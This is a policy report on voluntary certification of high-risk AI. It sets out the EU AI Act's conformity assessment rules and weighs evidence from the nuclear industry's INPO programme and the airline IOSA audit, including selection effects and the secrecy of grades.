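# Voluntary certification of high-risk AI and its record in nuclear power, aviation, medicine and chemicals

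## How certification works and which AI is high-risk

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, person or organisation meets a specified standard. The standard can cover a refrigerator's energy use, a welder's skill or a factory's record-keeping. Governments make some certificates compulsory, but many are voluntary, meaning that a company requests the check, and usually pays for it, without being legally required to. Nuclear power, aviation, hospitals and the chemical industry have run voluntary programmes for decades, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) can now get certificates too. The older programmes provide most of the evidence on whether voluntary certification could be useful for AI systems whose failure can seriously harm people.

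Certification addresses a gap in knowledge. A job applicant rejected by software cannot see how the software works or how often it misjudges people. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is only slightly better placed. The maker has the test results, the training data and the list of known faults. In its *AI Act* overview, the European Commission gives the examples of hiring and public benefits, where it is hard to tell whether a decision was unfair if nobody can find out why the system made it.

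*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) divides the information gap into two problems: picking a good supplier, and checking afterwards that the supplier does what it agreed to do. It also sorts a product's hidden qualities by how hard they are to see. Bias in a hiring tool is a "credence attribute". It shows up only as a pattern over many cases, so an applicant learns almost nothing from one rejection, but an assessor with ten thousand decisions might learn a good deal. How thoroughly the maker tested the tool before release is a "Potemkin attribute", which no one can observe from outside the company, however long they watch. Someone has to go inside and look, which is the basic case for an independent assessor. Certification may also encourage careful testing by letting companies get public credit for it.

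### One certificate from start to finish

Suppose the maker of a program that ranks job applicants wants it certified. First, a standards body, an industry association or a government must publish requirements specific enough that a product can fail them. "Measure the error rate for men and women separately and record the result" is specific enough, while "be fair" is too vague. The maker then applies to a certifier, which issues the certificate and can withdraw it. The application defines the certificate's scope, including the program's version and use. A certificate for version 3 in office recruitment doesn't cover version 4, or the use of version 3 to hire pilots.

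Next, an assessor, who may work for the certifier or for a separate firm, compares the evidence with the standard. The evidence includes design documents, test results, records of complaints, interviews with staff and perhaps access to the program itself. Cihon and colleagues point out that assessments range from a review of the application papers to an audit of systems and processes. The management research they review supports using independent assessors who gather their own evidence, since an applicant who picks all the documents can mislead. The certifier then grants the certificate, refuses it, or holds it back until the maker corrects particular faults.

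A certificate describes a product or company on the day of the assessment. Surveillance, meaning checks after the certificate is issued, shows whether that description is still accurate. If these checks find serious failings, the certifier can withdraw the certificate. Most certificates also expire after a fixed period, often three years for those covering a company's management, and renewal requires a new assessment. Cihon and colleagues argue that failing should seriously hurt a company's reputation or sales, but that the assessment should not be so burdensome that good companies stay away. It is hard to achieve both because strict checks are burdensome.

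Even a complete process can go wrong. The certifier may approve a product that fails the standard or reject one that meets it. The standard itself may also be poor, in which case companies can comply and every certificate can be accurate without making anyone safer. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. Once better datasets appear, the rule holds the certified systems back.

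### Who checks, and what the certificate is about

A company can also declare that it meets a standard. Self-declaration is quick and cheap, but it creates an obvious conflict of interest, which audits and legal liability can reduce. Alternatively, a customer can do the checking, as when a bank sends its own engineers to examine a supplier's software. The customer has a stake in the result and can walk away from the contract, but it usually keeps its findings to itself, so the next customer has to repeat the work. An assessment by an outside body can serve every buyer. Strictly speaking, only this third arrangement is certification, though some authors write of "self-certification".

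Buyers then need a reason to trust the outside body. Usually this is accreditation, in which a national body checks that a certifier is competent and impartial. The Portuguese government's guide *Certification and Conformity Assessment* describes the European Union's official AI assessors as independent entities with national accreditation to audit, review documents and test systems. An "accredited" hospital, by contrast, is one that holds a certificate itself.

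What a certificate covers matters as much as who issues it. An organisation certificate covers how a company manages its work. The best-known basis for one is ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. A certified company with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous product. A product certificate covers a particular system, or one version of it, and soon goes out of date if the maker updates the software every week. A certificate for a person attests to their training or skill but provides little information about what their employer goes on to build.

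It is difficult to establish whether any of these certificates makes companies behave better. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. They take this to support the view that a well-designed programme can change what companies do. But these findings are correlations, and they would look the same if certification changed nothing and cleaner companies were the ones that applied, which is known as the selection effect. The same review reports that companies with higher revenues tend to implement a standard more fully because they can afford to, and a prior difference of this kind could produce a misleading result. A convincing study has to follow companies from before they joined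 and compare them with similar companies that stayed out. The bias can also run the other way if a cheap certificate attracts the companies with the most to hide.

### Degrees of "voluntary"

Voluntary certification schemes differ in what a company gains from taking part. In some, it gains only the knowledge that it passed. The incentive is stronger when customers prefer certified suppliers, and if enough of them do, a programme can succeed without government regulation. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) suggested that a sufficiently rigorous and independent voluntary scheme for AI could help buyers choose between products and push makers to compete on trustworthiness.

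Governments can add a legal reward, such as a tax credit or a safe harbour, which gives a company some protection from lawsuits if it holds a certificate or follows a standard. A government goes further when it grants deemed status, which means it accepts a private certificate as proof that the holder meets the government's own requirements, as happens with American hospitals. Sometimes the main customers, the insurers or the trade association will not deal with a company that lacks a certificate, so the company can legally refuse certification, but doing so could ruin it.

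Beyond that point, certification becomes mandatory. NTIA treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It thought this impractical for all AI systems and noted the concern that licensing would protect large established companies from newcomers. The research that Cihon and colleagues review finds higher compliance in mandatory programmes, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective. If nearly every company in an industry holds a certificate, this may be because of a rule about payments or contracts rather than confidence in the certificate.

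### The EU's definition of high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, defines "high-risk" in detail, based on what a system is for. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Under Article 6, a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk is through product safety law. It does so if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. The products covered include medical devices and toys, and one of the Commission's examples is AI in robot-assisted surgery. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component to make it narrower. The component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks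 to health, safety or property, or its failure must endanger them. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, determines the intended purpose, so it has some say in how its system is classified, but it has less say over whether the system's failure would be dangerous.

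The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. An AI safety component in an industrial press can still be high-risk, but the requirements are to apply to it through the machinery rules.

An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Having a human make the final decision does not exempt a system. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished. This exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals.

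The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples from recruitment. A tool that scores answers and ranks the applicants for interview is high-risk, and so is one that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement. A program that only schedules interviews falls under the exception for narrow tasks. A tool that helps job-seekers tailor their own CVs is not on the high-risk list, because the candidate controls it rather than the employer. Providers apply the exceptions themselves, without prior approval. A provider that considers its listed system harmless must write down its reasoning, register the system and give the reasoning to the authorities on request.

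### Who needs an outside assessor, and from when

In the EU AI Act, a "notified body" is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. The following rules apply under *Article 43* and the amended timetable.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before it goes on the market | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | A notified body, or the provider itself if it has fully applied the official standards | 2 December 2027 |
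| The seven other listed areas, including recruitment | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, and AI that is itself such a product | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

For recruitment software, exam scoring and credit scoring, the law requires an assessment but no outside assessor. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, requires the provider to verify its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and check its design and development process. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines much the same material and then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. The main difference is that the notified body, an outside assessor, reviews the material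 instead of the provider. Under either procedure, a substantial modification to the AI system requires a new assessment.

European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and the law presumes that a system that conforms to one meets the matching requirements. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A provider of biometric systems will have to use a notified body unless the remaining standards arrive or the Commission issues its own specifications. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on standards and skip the outside assessment, and the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*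 (2026), preserves that choice. But manufacturers can use it only with standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so in practice it is not yet available.

Notified bodies are in short supply as well. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation for AI work might not begin until early 2027. As a stopgap, the amendment lets existing product assessors also check the AI requirements under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

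The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but EU lawmakers postponed them because the standards, the national authorities and the assessment arrangements were not ready. A system already on the market by the new dates must comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

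These rules leave plenty of room for voluntary certificates. A maker of recruitment software can seek one now, a year before its legal duties begin, and the European Commission's voluntary AI Pact invites companies to meet the Act's key obligations early. The maker can also seek one after December 2027, when EU law will still let it assess itself, or in a country with no comparable law. It cannot give an EU authority the certificate in place of the legal assessment, because only harmonised standards bring the presumption of compliance. The Commission could also change the self-assessment rule by extending assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas. In doing so, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies exist to take over.

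## Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident asked for strict government standards, but it also told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months after that recommendation, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that inspects and grades its members' plants. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still licenses the plants and enforces the law, while INPO is meant to push them further than the law requires.

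No statute requires a utility to join INPO, but every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). In January 2025 INPO had 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has.

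The utilities joined INPO because an accident at one plant could turn the public against nuclear power and ruin all of them, however well they ran their own reactors. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, quotes Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees writes that each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island, and that afterwards they united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Their fear of a backlash was reasonable, since the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan stalled an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon it, as *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) recounts.

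### How INPO evaluates a plant

An INPO evaluation follows much the same steps as certification but produces a grade instead of a certificate. It starts from a standard, called the "performance objectives and criteria", which INPO writes with its members. The criteria cover operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection and training, as well as things no single department controls, such as whether the plant learns from its mistakes. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the objectives as difficult to achieve consistently, and they often exceed the NRC's requirements. The plants know the objectives in advance, and Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, compares them to an "open book quiz" in the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*.

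When the oil spill commission described INPO's inspections, a team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers borrowed for that one evaluation, none from the utility under inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, then a week or two writing up its findings and going over them with INPO's president. On site, it watched the control-room crew handle emergencies on a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would encourage box-ticking. The borrowed peers also took ideas back to their own utilities. INPO expected to borrow about 650 peers for short assignments in 2025.

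The team's report lists the plant's strengths and its "areas for improvement". The utility has to respond with specific commitments, and later teams check whether the changes worked. At an exit meeting, the utility's chief executive hears the results and the overall grade in private. Team members may also pass on worries they cannot yet document. Grading began in 1983. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means that the margin of nuclear safety has shrunk substantially. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

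INPO has since reduced the burden on good performers. Full reviews, which INPO conducts under the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), now alternate with smaller visits about every two years. The smaller visits have a core team of four, and INPO adds people depending on the plant's performance. Between visits, INPO staff follow data from every plant and intervene if they see signs of decline. This is much closer surveillance than most certificates involve. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, reports that just under 70% of stations were in the category that receives the least attention, and that INPO wants 90% in it by 2030.

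### Why utilities act on the findings

INPO has no legal power over a utility, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 member utilities in a private room at its annual conference and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the larger conference dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the sites with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer likened to winning an Academy Award. One chief executive said that the process got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other executives might offer to lend staff to the struggling plant, since an accident there would affect them too.

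Insurance adds a financial penalty. The plants' owners insure against physical damage, decontamination costs and interruptions to production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry mutual. NEIL sees INPO's grades and charges lower premiums for sites with the best grades. It also requires plant owners to be active members of INPO or to show how they will get equivalent oversight. No owner had tried the alternative when the commission wrote, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss removing cover from any utility that left INPO. Ellis lists an "ultimatum" of mandatory membership among the reasons INPO works, and in practice a utility that wants to keep running a reactor has little choice but to join.

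If a member company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to the chief executive, then to the board of directors, and can finally suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member.

The NRC's legal powers also matter. INPO tells a utility about any violation that the utility must report to the NRC, and if the utility doesn't report it, INPO has to make sure someone does. The oil spill commission thought industry self-policing could only supplement government oversight. As a warning, it cited a voluntary programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after firms such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices.

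### Training accreditation and the regulator's reliance on it

INPO's programme includes something very close to a certificate for the training of operators, maintenance workers and technical staff. INPO calls this accreditation, as hospitals do. INPO's staff examine a utility's training programme, but a separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, makes the decision. Gallier reports that five members sit on each case and that three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation, which utilities must renew every six years.

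The NRC has had its own training rule since 1993 and accepts that the board's standards meet it. In effect, this is deemed status. The NRC reviews the process every year and can send observers to the board's sessions. INPO took the sensible precaution of separating the examiners from the decision-makers for the one activity with a direct link to federal regulation, but it decides the plant grades itself.

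The NRC's reliance on INPO has sometimes extended beyond training. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back special team inspections of how plants were managed because INPO was doing similar work. GAO also found that, in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private. One case concerned faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

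Camacho reports that in 2026 the NRC planned to reduce inspections at power plants, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may well be true, but if a voluntary programme works partly because a regulator backs it, its success is a poor reason for the regulator to inspect less.

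### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1980. According to INPO, the typical plant in the early 1980s had a capacity factor of 63%, meaning that it generated 63% of what it could have generated at full power all year. It also had six automatic scrams, or emergency shutdowns, a year. By 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91% and most plants had no automatic scrams in a year. Collective radiation doses and industrial accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven. At the end of 2024 the median capability factor, a similar measure, was above 93%. There have been setbacks, including a rise in scrams in late 2023 and early 2024 that INPO traced mainly to equipment such as transformers, turbine generators and feedwater systems.

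It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, which avoids the selection effect but leaves no American plants outside INPO for comparison. Foreign plants are not a clean comparison, because operators around the world set up WANO, with its own peer reviews, about ten years after INPO.

In *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Khan (1998) used a computer simulation to model how information flows between INPO and the industry. Khan then connected this to an existing model of a nuclear utility to represent what the utility learns from INPO. Camacho summarises the results as fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, even where INPO's work was ostensibly about safety. The simulation is better evidence of how INPO could help than of how much it did help, because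 its results depend on assumptions about learning that could not be tested against a plant without INPO.

Several other things changed over the same period:

- **Regulation.** The commission on Three Mile Island wanted strict standards from the regulator as well as self-policing, so both kinds of pressure increased after the accident.
- **Technology.** Utilities replaced worn-out steam generators and adopted better methods of finding cracks. INPO's 2007 report itself gives the new steam generators some of the credit.
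- **Deregulation.** When states opened their electricity markets to competition, many owners had more to gain from extra output and invested in getting it.

The average capacity factor was still only about 71% in 1992, so most of the rise came more than a decade after INPO's founding. That timing is consistent with deregulation having a large effect in the later years, but also with INPO becoming more effective as it gained influence.

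INPO's work on particular faults provides somewhat more direct evidence. Failures of main generators that interrupted production or prolonged an outage doubled between 1999 and 2003, and scrams from generator problems rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began sending specialist teams to plants in 2004, and by 2007 the trend had stabilised. But INPO tends to step in when a problem is unusually bad, and some unusually bad years would be followed by better ones anyway. Overall, INPO probably helped, because it gave plants warnings and advice they would otherwise have lacked, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

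The numbers also measure reliability more than safety. A plant makes more money when it avoids scrams and runs at full power. Jeff Place, a senior INPO executive, estimates that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. Serious accidents are so rare that a plant can neglect a dangerous fault for years without its performance figures showing it.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

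According to the oil spill commission, INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in December 1984. The problems included employees asleep on the job. The response did not satisfy INPO, which scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent letters setting out its concerns. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a recovery plan. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

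The commission treats this as the episode that established INPO's authority, and the later events support that view. But INPO had known about the problems for more than two years, and neither its private warnings nor pressure from other utilities had fixed them. The reactors stopped only after a legal order. The case is good evidence that INPO could find a badly run plant and, with the NRC's help, get its managers replaced. It is also evidence that determined managers could ignore INPO for a long time, at least in the 1980s.

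At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, serious corrosion went undetected for years. Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of it leaked through cracked tubes onto the reactor vessel's steel lid and ate into the metal. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when workers found the cavity in 2002, only 6.35 mm of stainless-steel lining remained at a spot normally protected by 165 mm of carbon steel. An NRC team concluded that evidence of corrosion had existed since at least 1998 and that the utility had missed several chances to notice it. GAO (2004) called the incident the most serious safety issue to confront the US nuclear power industry since Three Mile Island.

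*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, which summarises a task force's findings on the corrosion at Davis-Besse, describes the incident as preventable. The task force blamed the NRC and the plant's owner, but also found that the nuclear industry had failed to review and follow up relevant experience from other plants. This finding does not name INPO, but it is a serious criticism of it, because spreading such lessons is one of INPO's main functions. INPO evaluated plants roughly every two years, so at least one of its teams probably visited Davis-Besse while the corrosion was spreading.

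INPO responded by telling every plant to discuss the case with its managers, assess its own respect for safety and investigate any unexplained readings. It also began specialist reviews of leaks and corrosion in 2003. These steps were reasonable, and INPO's teams checked that plants had taken them, but they came after the near miss. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had fixed its organisational problems.

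### The case for and against secret grades

INPO does not publish its grades, so outsiders cannot look up how it rated Davis-Besse before 2002. Its members may not give evaluation reports to outsiders or use them to gain a commercial advantage, and they must keep the reports out of lawsuits as far as possible.

The main argument for secrecy is that evaluators depend on plant workers to tell them about mistakes, and workers may keep quiet if their comments could end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. INPO argues that misuse of its reports would make members less forthcoming and its own criticism less candid. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the government may withhold commercial information that a company hands over voluntarily and would not normally make public, including the INPO reports held by the NRC.

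The campaigners who lost that case soon obtained some of the reports anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* describes how Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear project of the consumer group Public Citizen, compared confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 with the NRC's public ones. By Critical Mass's count, the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO found, and only 13 of 35 problems with training and qualifications. The NRC replied that INPO looked at matters beyond safety regulation and so would naturally have a longer list. This is a fair point about the totals, but a weakness in how operators train for emergencies is clearly relevant to safety, and people living near a plant had no lawful way to learn of it from INPO. The newspaper could not confirm that the leaked documents were authentic.

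Secrecy also makes it hard to judge INPO's independence. The utilities pay for INPO and their chief executives fill most of its board, so the Union of Concerned Scientists asked whether it could be impartial. INPO says it does not lobby for nuclear power, but in the 1990s it took the industry's side in a dispute with the regulator. Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that INPO accused NRC staff of intruding on the management of plants. Claims of progress are also hard to check. In January 2025 INPO wrote that its goal of halving serious equipment and operating events by 2030 was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true, but an outsider would need the data to know.

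Keeping reports confidential seems easier to defend than keeping grades confidential. A published grade would reveal little about what any worker said, though a utility with a bad one might become more defensive with the evaluators. INPO's grades influence a plant because its chief executive, peers and insurer see them and have power over it. The grades don't inform customers or neighbours, who can't see them. An AI certificate meant to help a hospital choose diagnostic software could not be confidential in this way, because the hospital would need to see the result.

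### Reactor start-ups and the limits of the model

Dozens of companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes. The other four gave no answer about joining.

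This is a smaller break than it sounds, because the supplier programme is separate from the full membership that plant operators hold, and many of the start-ups were years away from generating electricity. INPO had 11 reactor vendors in the programme, had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Place said these made up most of the front-runners in the new market.

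The start-ups still have reasons to hesitate. Aalo's adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said it was too early to commit fully while the NRC's plans for overseeing commercial microreactors were unclear. He said there were also questions about how to fit INPO's model to small reactors. Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, suggested that newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape because they have never experienced its benefits. Gallier also raises the protection of intellectual property, which Place called an understandable concern.

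INPO answers that the old logic still applies, because an accident at a start-up's reactor would hurt every nuclear company. It also argues that better reliability saves money, and that much of its experience will apply to the new plants because they will still have human operators and often conventional turbines and pumps. These arguments are good for the industry as a whole but weaker for an individual start-up, which bears the cost of joining now and may not have a working reactor for years.

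Ellis explained in 2015 why other industries would struggle to copy INPO. The utilities had shared a transforming crisis. They were mostly regional companies that competed little, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to keep from one another. The reactor start-ups differ on most of these points, and so do AI developers, which compete directly and guard their methods. The oil spill commission saw similar obstacles in offshore drilling but still recommended a safety institute for the industry, noting that the government could require companies to join in order to get access to federal waters.

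The start-ups may eventually face similar pressure. Those that apply for a licence under the NRC's established procedures will have to meet the NRC's training rule, and INPO is adapting its accreditation process for them. Insurers also consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. However, the pilot reactors can operate under the Department of Energy's authorisation, and in January 2026 INPO had not yet decided its role for those reactors.

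## Aviation: the airline safety audit and delegated aircraft approval

Airlines, like nuclear utilities, need a government licence and have added a private inspection programme. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body of more than 370 airlines, audits how an airline runs its operations and issues a voluntary certificate for the organisation. Aircraft designs need a separate product certificate. A manufacturer cannot sell an American-built airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, but the FAA lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking.

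### How the IATA audit works

The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) dates from 2003. Any airline with a national operating licence and at least one eligible aircraft can apply, whether or not it belongs to IATA. In January 2026 the registry listed 450 airlines, about 344 of them IATA members, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). They operated roughly 80% of the commercial flights in IATA's data.

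The standards cover eight areas: management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin, ground handling, cargo and security. An airline meets a standard only if it has written the procedure down and follows it. IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024) says that the technical content comes mainly from IATA's own publications and from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency whose standards governments are already supposed to apply. Where a standard draws on both European and American regulations, IATA uses the less stringent requirement. Unlike INPO's programme, IOSA mostly checks airlines from every country a second time against a common minimum.

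Before an audit, the airline sends IATA its manuals and a list showing which passage meets each standard. IATA then plans at least 30 auditor-days, the equivalent of six people working for five days. The auditors must visit the airline's headquarters or operating base in a week when it is flying, interview ordinary staff as well as managers, and watch certain activities.

If the airline breaches a standard, the auditors record a "finding", which the airline must correct. If it only falls short of a recommended practice, they record an "observation", and correcting that is optional. The airline has 45 days to agree a plan with IATA that deals with the root cause of each problem. A new applicant can take up to 12 months to finish the corrections, and joins the registry only after IATA has verified them.

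Registration lasts 24 months. To renew, an airline must close its audit findings before the old registration expires, although IATA can grant extensions. While registered, an airline must report accidents, penalties from regulators, mergers and serious financial trouble within 30 days. IATA can respond by ordering an extra audit at the airline's expense, or by suspending the airline or removing it from the registry. During an extra audit, the airline keeps its full registration, but IATA adds a note to the public registry.

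Outside firms approved by IATA used to carry out the audits. Since October 2024 the manual has allowed only IATA to conduct them. In a brief for airline executives, IATA argued that engaging the auditors directly would make audits more consistent. That is plausible, but the change also means that an association of airlines now writes the standards, picks the auditors, collects the fee and decides who is registered. A quality-assurance unit works separately from the programme's managers but is still part of IATA.

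The content of the audit has changed too. According to IATA's *IOSA Risk-based Approach* (2022), auditors used to work through the same checklist every two years. Now, when a registered airline renews, they sample the standards by priority and also rate how mature its safety systems are. New applicants still get a full audit. IATA (2023) confirmed that an airline can pass with a low maturity rating, because the scheme requires only conformity with the standards. The rating is confidential, like INPO's grades, so the public can see that an airline is on the registry but not whether it barely met the standards or far exceeded them.

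### Why airlines join

IATA, the main airline industry association, has required its members to pass the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) since 2006. Some governments also require IOSA registration or use it in their own oversight, which makes it only partly voluntary for the airlines they regulate.

Airlines also have a commercial reason to use IOSA. Under a code-share agreement, an airline sells seats on a partner's flights under its own name, so it needs some assurance that the partner is safe. Without a common audit, every airline that worked with that partner would have to send its own inspectors. With IOSA, an airline can ask to read the partner's existing report instead. Lillywhite's presentation for IATA, *The future of safety-auditing*, counted 355 audits in 2021 and 4,650 exchanges of audit reports. An airline that reads a report remains as responsible for its decision as if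 it had done the audit itself.

This arrangement avoids part of the problem with INPO's secrecy because businesses that rely on an airline can see the details, though passengers cannot. The audited airline owns the report and decides who may read it, readers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and IATA refuses access to anyone whose legal duties could lead to publication. A regulator can ask to see a report but needs the airline's permission. A similar system for AI could let a hospital read the full assessment of a diagnostic program while the public saw only a register.

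### Accident rates and the selection effect

Airlines on the registry have less than half as many accidents per flight as other airlines. IATA (2026) reports 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 for registered airlines and 2.55 for the rest. Over 2021 to 2025, the rates were 0.92 and 2.40. IATA defines an accident as a death, the loss of the aircraft, or major damage that costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. The figures exclude aircraft under 5,700 kg. Eight of the 51 accidents in 2025 were fatal, and the most common types included tail strikes, landing-gear failures and aircraft leaving the runway.

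IATA, which sells the audits, takes the gap as evidence that they work, but the gap could be partly a selection effect.

Registered and unregistered airlines differ in the type of aircraft they fly. In 2025 turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03. IATA says that unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops, though its totals imply that turboprops made up less than half of their flights. Even so, aircraft type could have a large effect on their accident rate. If unregistered airlines had flown every turboprop in the data, and each type of aircraft had accidents at its worldwide average rate, these airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights even if the audit did nothing. Their actual rate was close to that.

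That calculation exaggerates the effect, because the high average for turboprops partly reflects which airlines fly them. Turboprops operated by IATA members had only 1.08 accidents per million flights. Members' jets had 0.70, and IATA's totals imply a rate above 2 for non-members' jets. Aircraft type probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

Region also matters. IATA gives regional figures for member and non-member airlines, which is close to the split between registered and unregistered airlines but not identical.

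| Region, 2025 | Accidents | Members, per million flights | Non-members, per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 1.60 | 22.62 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 4 | 0.00 | 5.70 |
| Europe | 11 | 0.92 | 1.96 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 5 | 0.45 | 6.79 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1 | 0.00 | 7.80 |
| North America | 16 | 0.99 | 5.54 |
| North Asia | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
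| World | 51 | 0.72 | 3.09 |

Members did better in six of the eight regions, so geography alone doesn't explain the difference. But some of these rates depend on a single accident, and a region contains countries with very different regulators. Government oversight varies. Between 2019 and 2023, states in Africa completed 19% of accident investigation reports in line with their international obligations, compared with 63% worldwide. An airline with modern jets, plenty of money and a strict national regulator would be safer than average even without IOSA, and would also find the audit easier to pass.

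Registered airlines that don't belong to IATA offer another rough test. If the audit caused most of the difference, their accident rate should be close to that of IATA's members. IATA's totals imply that they had about nine accidents in 2025 in one to two million flights, a worse rate than that of unregistered airlines, but only about one in 2024 in a similar number of flights. These numbers are too small to settle much, but they give some reason to doubt that registration alone makes an airline as safe as IATA's members.

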